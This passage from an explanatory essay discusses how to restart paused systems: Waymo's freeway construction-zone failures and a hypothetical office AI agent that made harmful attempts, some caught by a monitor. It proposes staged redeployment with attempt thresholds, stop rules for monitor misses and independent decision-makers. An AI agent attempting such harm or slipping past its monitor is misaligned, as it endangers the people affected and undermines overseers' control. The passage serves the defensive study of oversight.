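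Counting construction zones is a more relevant way to measure exposure, but the count should include only freeway closures. In May, Waymo said that its cars passed through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, as reported in FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the 13 events in April and May come to about one in 29,000 passages. But the total presumably includes city streets, where most Waymo cars drive, and the recall filing doesn't include the number of freeway closures the cars approached.

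The events also came in groups, with the 13 in the filing and the three on 5 November falling on only four dates. The cars share the same software, so a long quiet period may only mean that they haven't met another confusing closure. Public rides had been back for about 14 weeks when the three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame on 5 November.

The average still matters when choosing a response. If passengers switch to human drivers, and Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The ban would make road workers safer but might put passengers and other drivers at greater risk. The DMV barred the cars from freeways but left them running on city streets, where their record is strongest, which seems a sensible use of both kinds of evidence.

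### A staged return for the office agent

Claim 1 needs 30,000 live tasks without an attempt. At full volume this takes 15 days, but at 5% of volume, or 100 tasks a day, it takes 300 days. The supplier would probably have replaced the model by then, and the company would have to start again.

The risk of collecting evidence depends on how many tasks the agent runs, not how quickly it runs them. If the repair achieved nothing, the agent would still cause about 1.5 serious harms a year at full volume, the best guess from the twelfth attempt, or about one for every 500,000 tasks. Collecting 30,000 tasks would then carry about a 6% chance of serious harm, whether it took 15 days or 300.

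A low volume limits how much the agent does between a failure and its discovery. If the company needs a week to notice a missed attempt, the agent will do another 14,000 tasks at full volume, but 700 at 5%. A low volume also lets people check every task. At 5%, the agent does 100 tasks a day, which one person can read in under two hours at a minute each. The company should therefore start small, while a bad surprise is most likely, and increase the volume once it has ruled out the worst possibilities.

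The plan could look like this, with the numbers fixed before the restart:

| Stage | Tasks a day | Days | Total tasks by the end | Move on with at most | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person reads every task the same day | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1 attempt | 2 attempts |
| 2. One full-time reader checks every task | 500 | 30 | 17,000 | 1 attempt | 5 attempts |
| 3. People read a sample | 2,000 | 16 | 49,000 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts |

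The count of attempts carries over from one stage to the next and includes attempts the monitor stops. One attempt in 49,000 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of 0.97 in 10,000, just under the limit in claim 1. The whole plan takes 66 days, compared with about 25 days at full volume and 490 days at 5% of full volume.

An agent exactly at the limit would reach each stopping number about 2% to 3% of the time. If the total falls between the two thresholds, the company runs the agent at 500 tasks a day while investigators read the transcripts. At any stage, the company stops the agent if the monitor misses a single attempt. This rule is strict, but if the agent and monitor are both at their new limits, a miss should occur during the plan less than 2% of the time.

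The first stage can detect only a disastrous repair. An agent as bad as the old one would pass it about 92% of the time, but would make few enough attempts to leave stage 2 only about 9% of the time. A repaired agent that makes one attempt in 50,000 tasks would meet the stage 2 condition about 95% of the time and the final condition only about 75% of the time, so even a good agent may need longer.

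California also uses stages for new driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that crashes probably happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Like the office agent's first stage, this mostly filters out very bad systems.

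### The cost of staying offline

People who want a system back quickly often have good reasons. Waymo's freeway rides had shortened some trips on the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take 45 minutes or more than an hour. Inquisitr reports that customers will now also pay more because the cars must take longer routes on local roads. OpenAI's summer pause delayed some safety research.

The office agent's plan is expensive too. Over 66 days the agent would normally do 132,000 tasks, but the plan allows only 49,000. If each of the other 83,000 takes an employee five minutes, the company pays for about 6,900 hours of work. A manager could reasonably call this excessive for an agent that has never harmed anyone.

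The company can respond to cost pressure by making the plan cheaper without relaxing the thresholds. If it can detect attempts the monitor missed within an hour, it can safely shorten the early stages. It can also give the agent the slowest and least sensitive work first, which saves more staff time per task but provides less evidence about other work. Cost is a good reason to choose one plan over another if both keep the risk within the limit. But it isn't evidence that the monitor works, and people under pressure to cut costs may start to interpret the evidence more generously.

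### Who should decide

Developers currently make most restart decisions themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI writes that "we concluded" access could be restored, but does not name who decided. Waymo's recall filing similarly identifies the committee that restricted freeway driving and the board that ordered the recall, but not who approved the return.

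The developer knows the system best and can act fastest. But it also gains the most from redeployment, and its staff may have spent weeks on the repair they are judging.

Embedded outside assessors could correct some of this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

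Such assessors could have seen the counts missing from OpenAI's July account and questioned the severity grades. But having access and being able to publish doesn't let them block a restart, so a developer could presumably go ahead over their objections and accept the embarrassment. There are also few such assessors. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, and METR is part of both new arrangements. More established security firms might add independence, though they may know less about how AI models misbehave.

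A regulator can refuse to allow redeployment. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and the DMV has set no date for its decision. The threat of refusal is credible because another driverless car company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to the California State Assembly. But the DMV depends largely on Waymo's evidence, and it imposed the November bar only after the repair had failed on the road. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for accidents they allowed than for benefits they delayed.

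US developers of frontier AI need no comparable permit to restart a model. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such rules might eventually let someone outside the company refuse a restart. They would have to cover internal use to apply to a case like the long-running model. OpenAI already applies its own governance framework to some internal models when the risk is that they could circumvent oversight.

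Giving an outsider the power to refuse a restart seems most justified when a failure could seriously harm people who have no say in the decision, such as road workers. Requiring this for every office agent would be excessive. The company in the example can instead give the decision to its head of internal audit, who did not build the repair and whose budget does not depend on the agent. The head of audit asks an outside engineer to check the monitor's test results, has the experts reassess claim 3, and signs the list of remaining doubts. The agent then goes back to work at 100 tasks a day.
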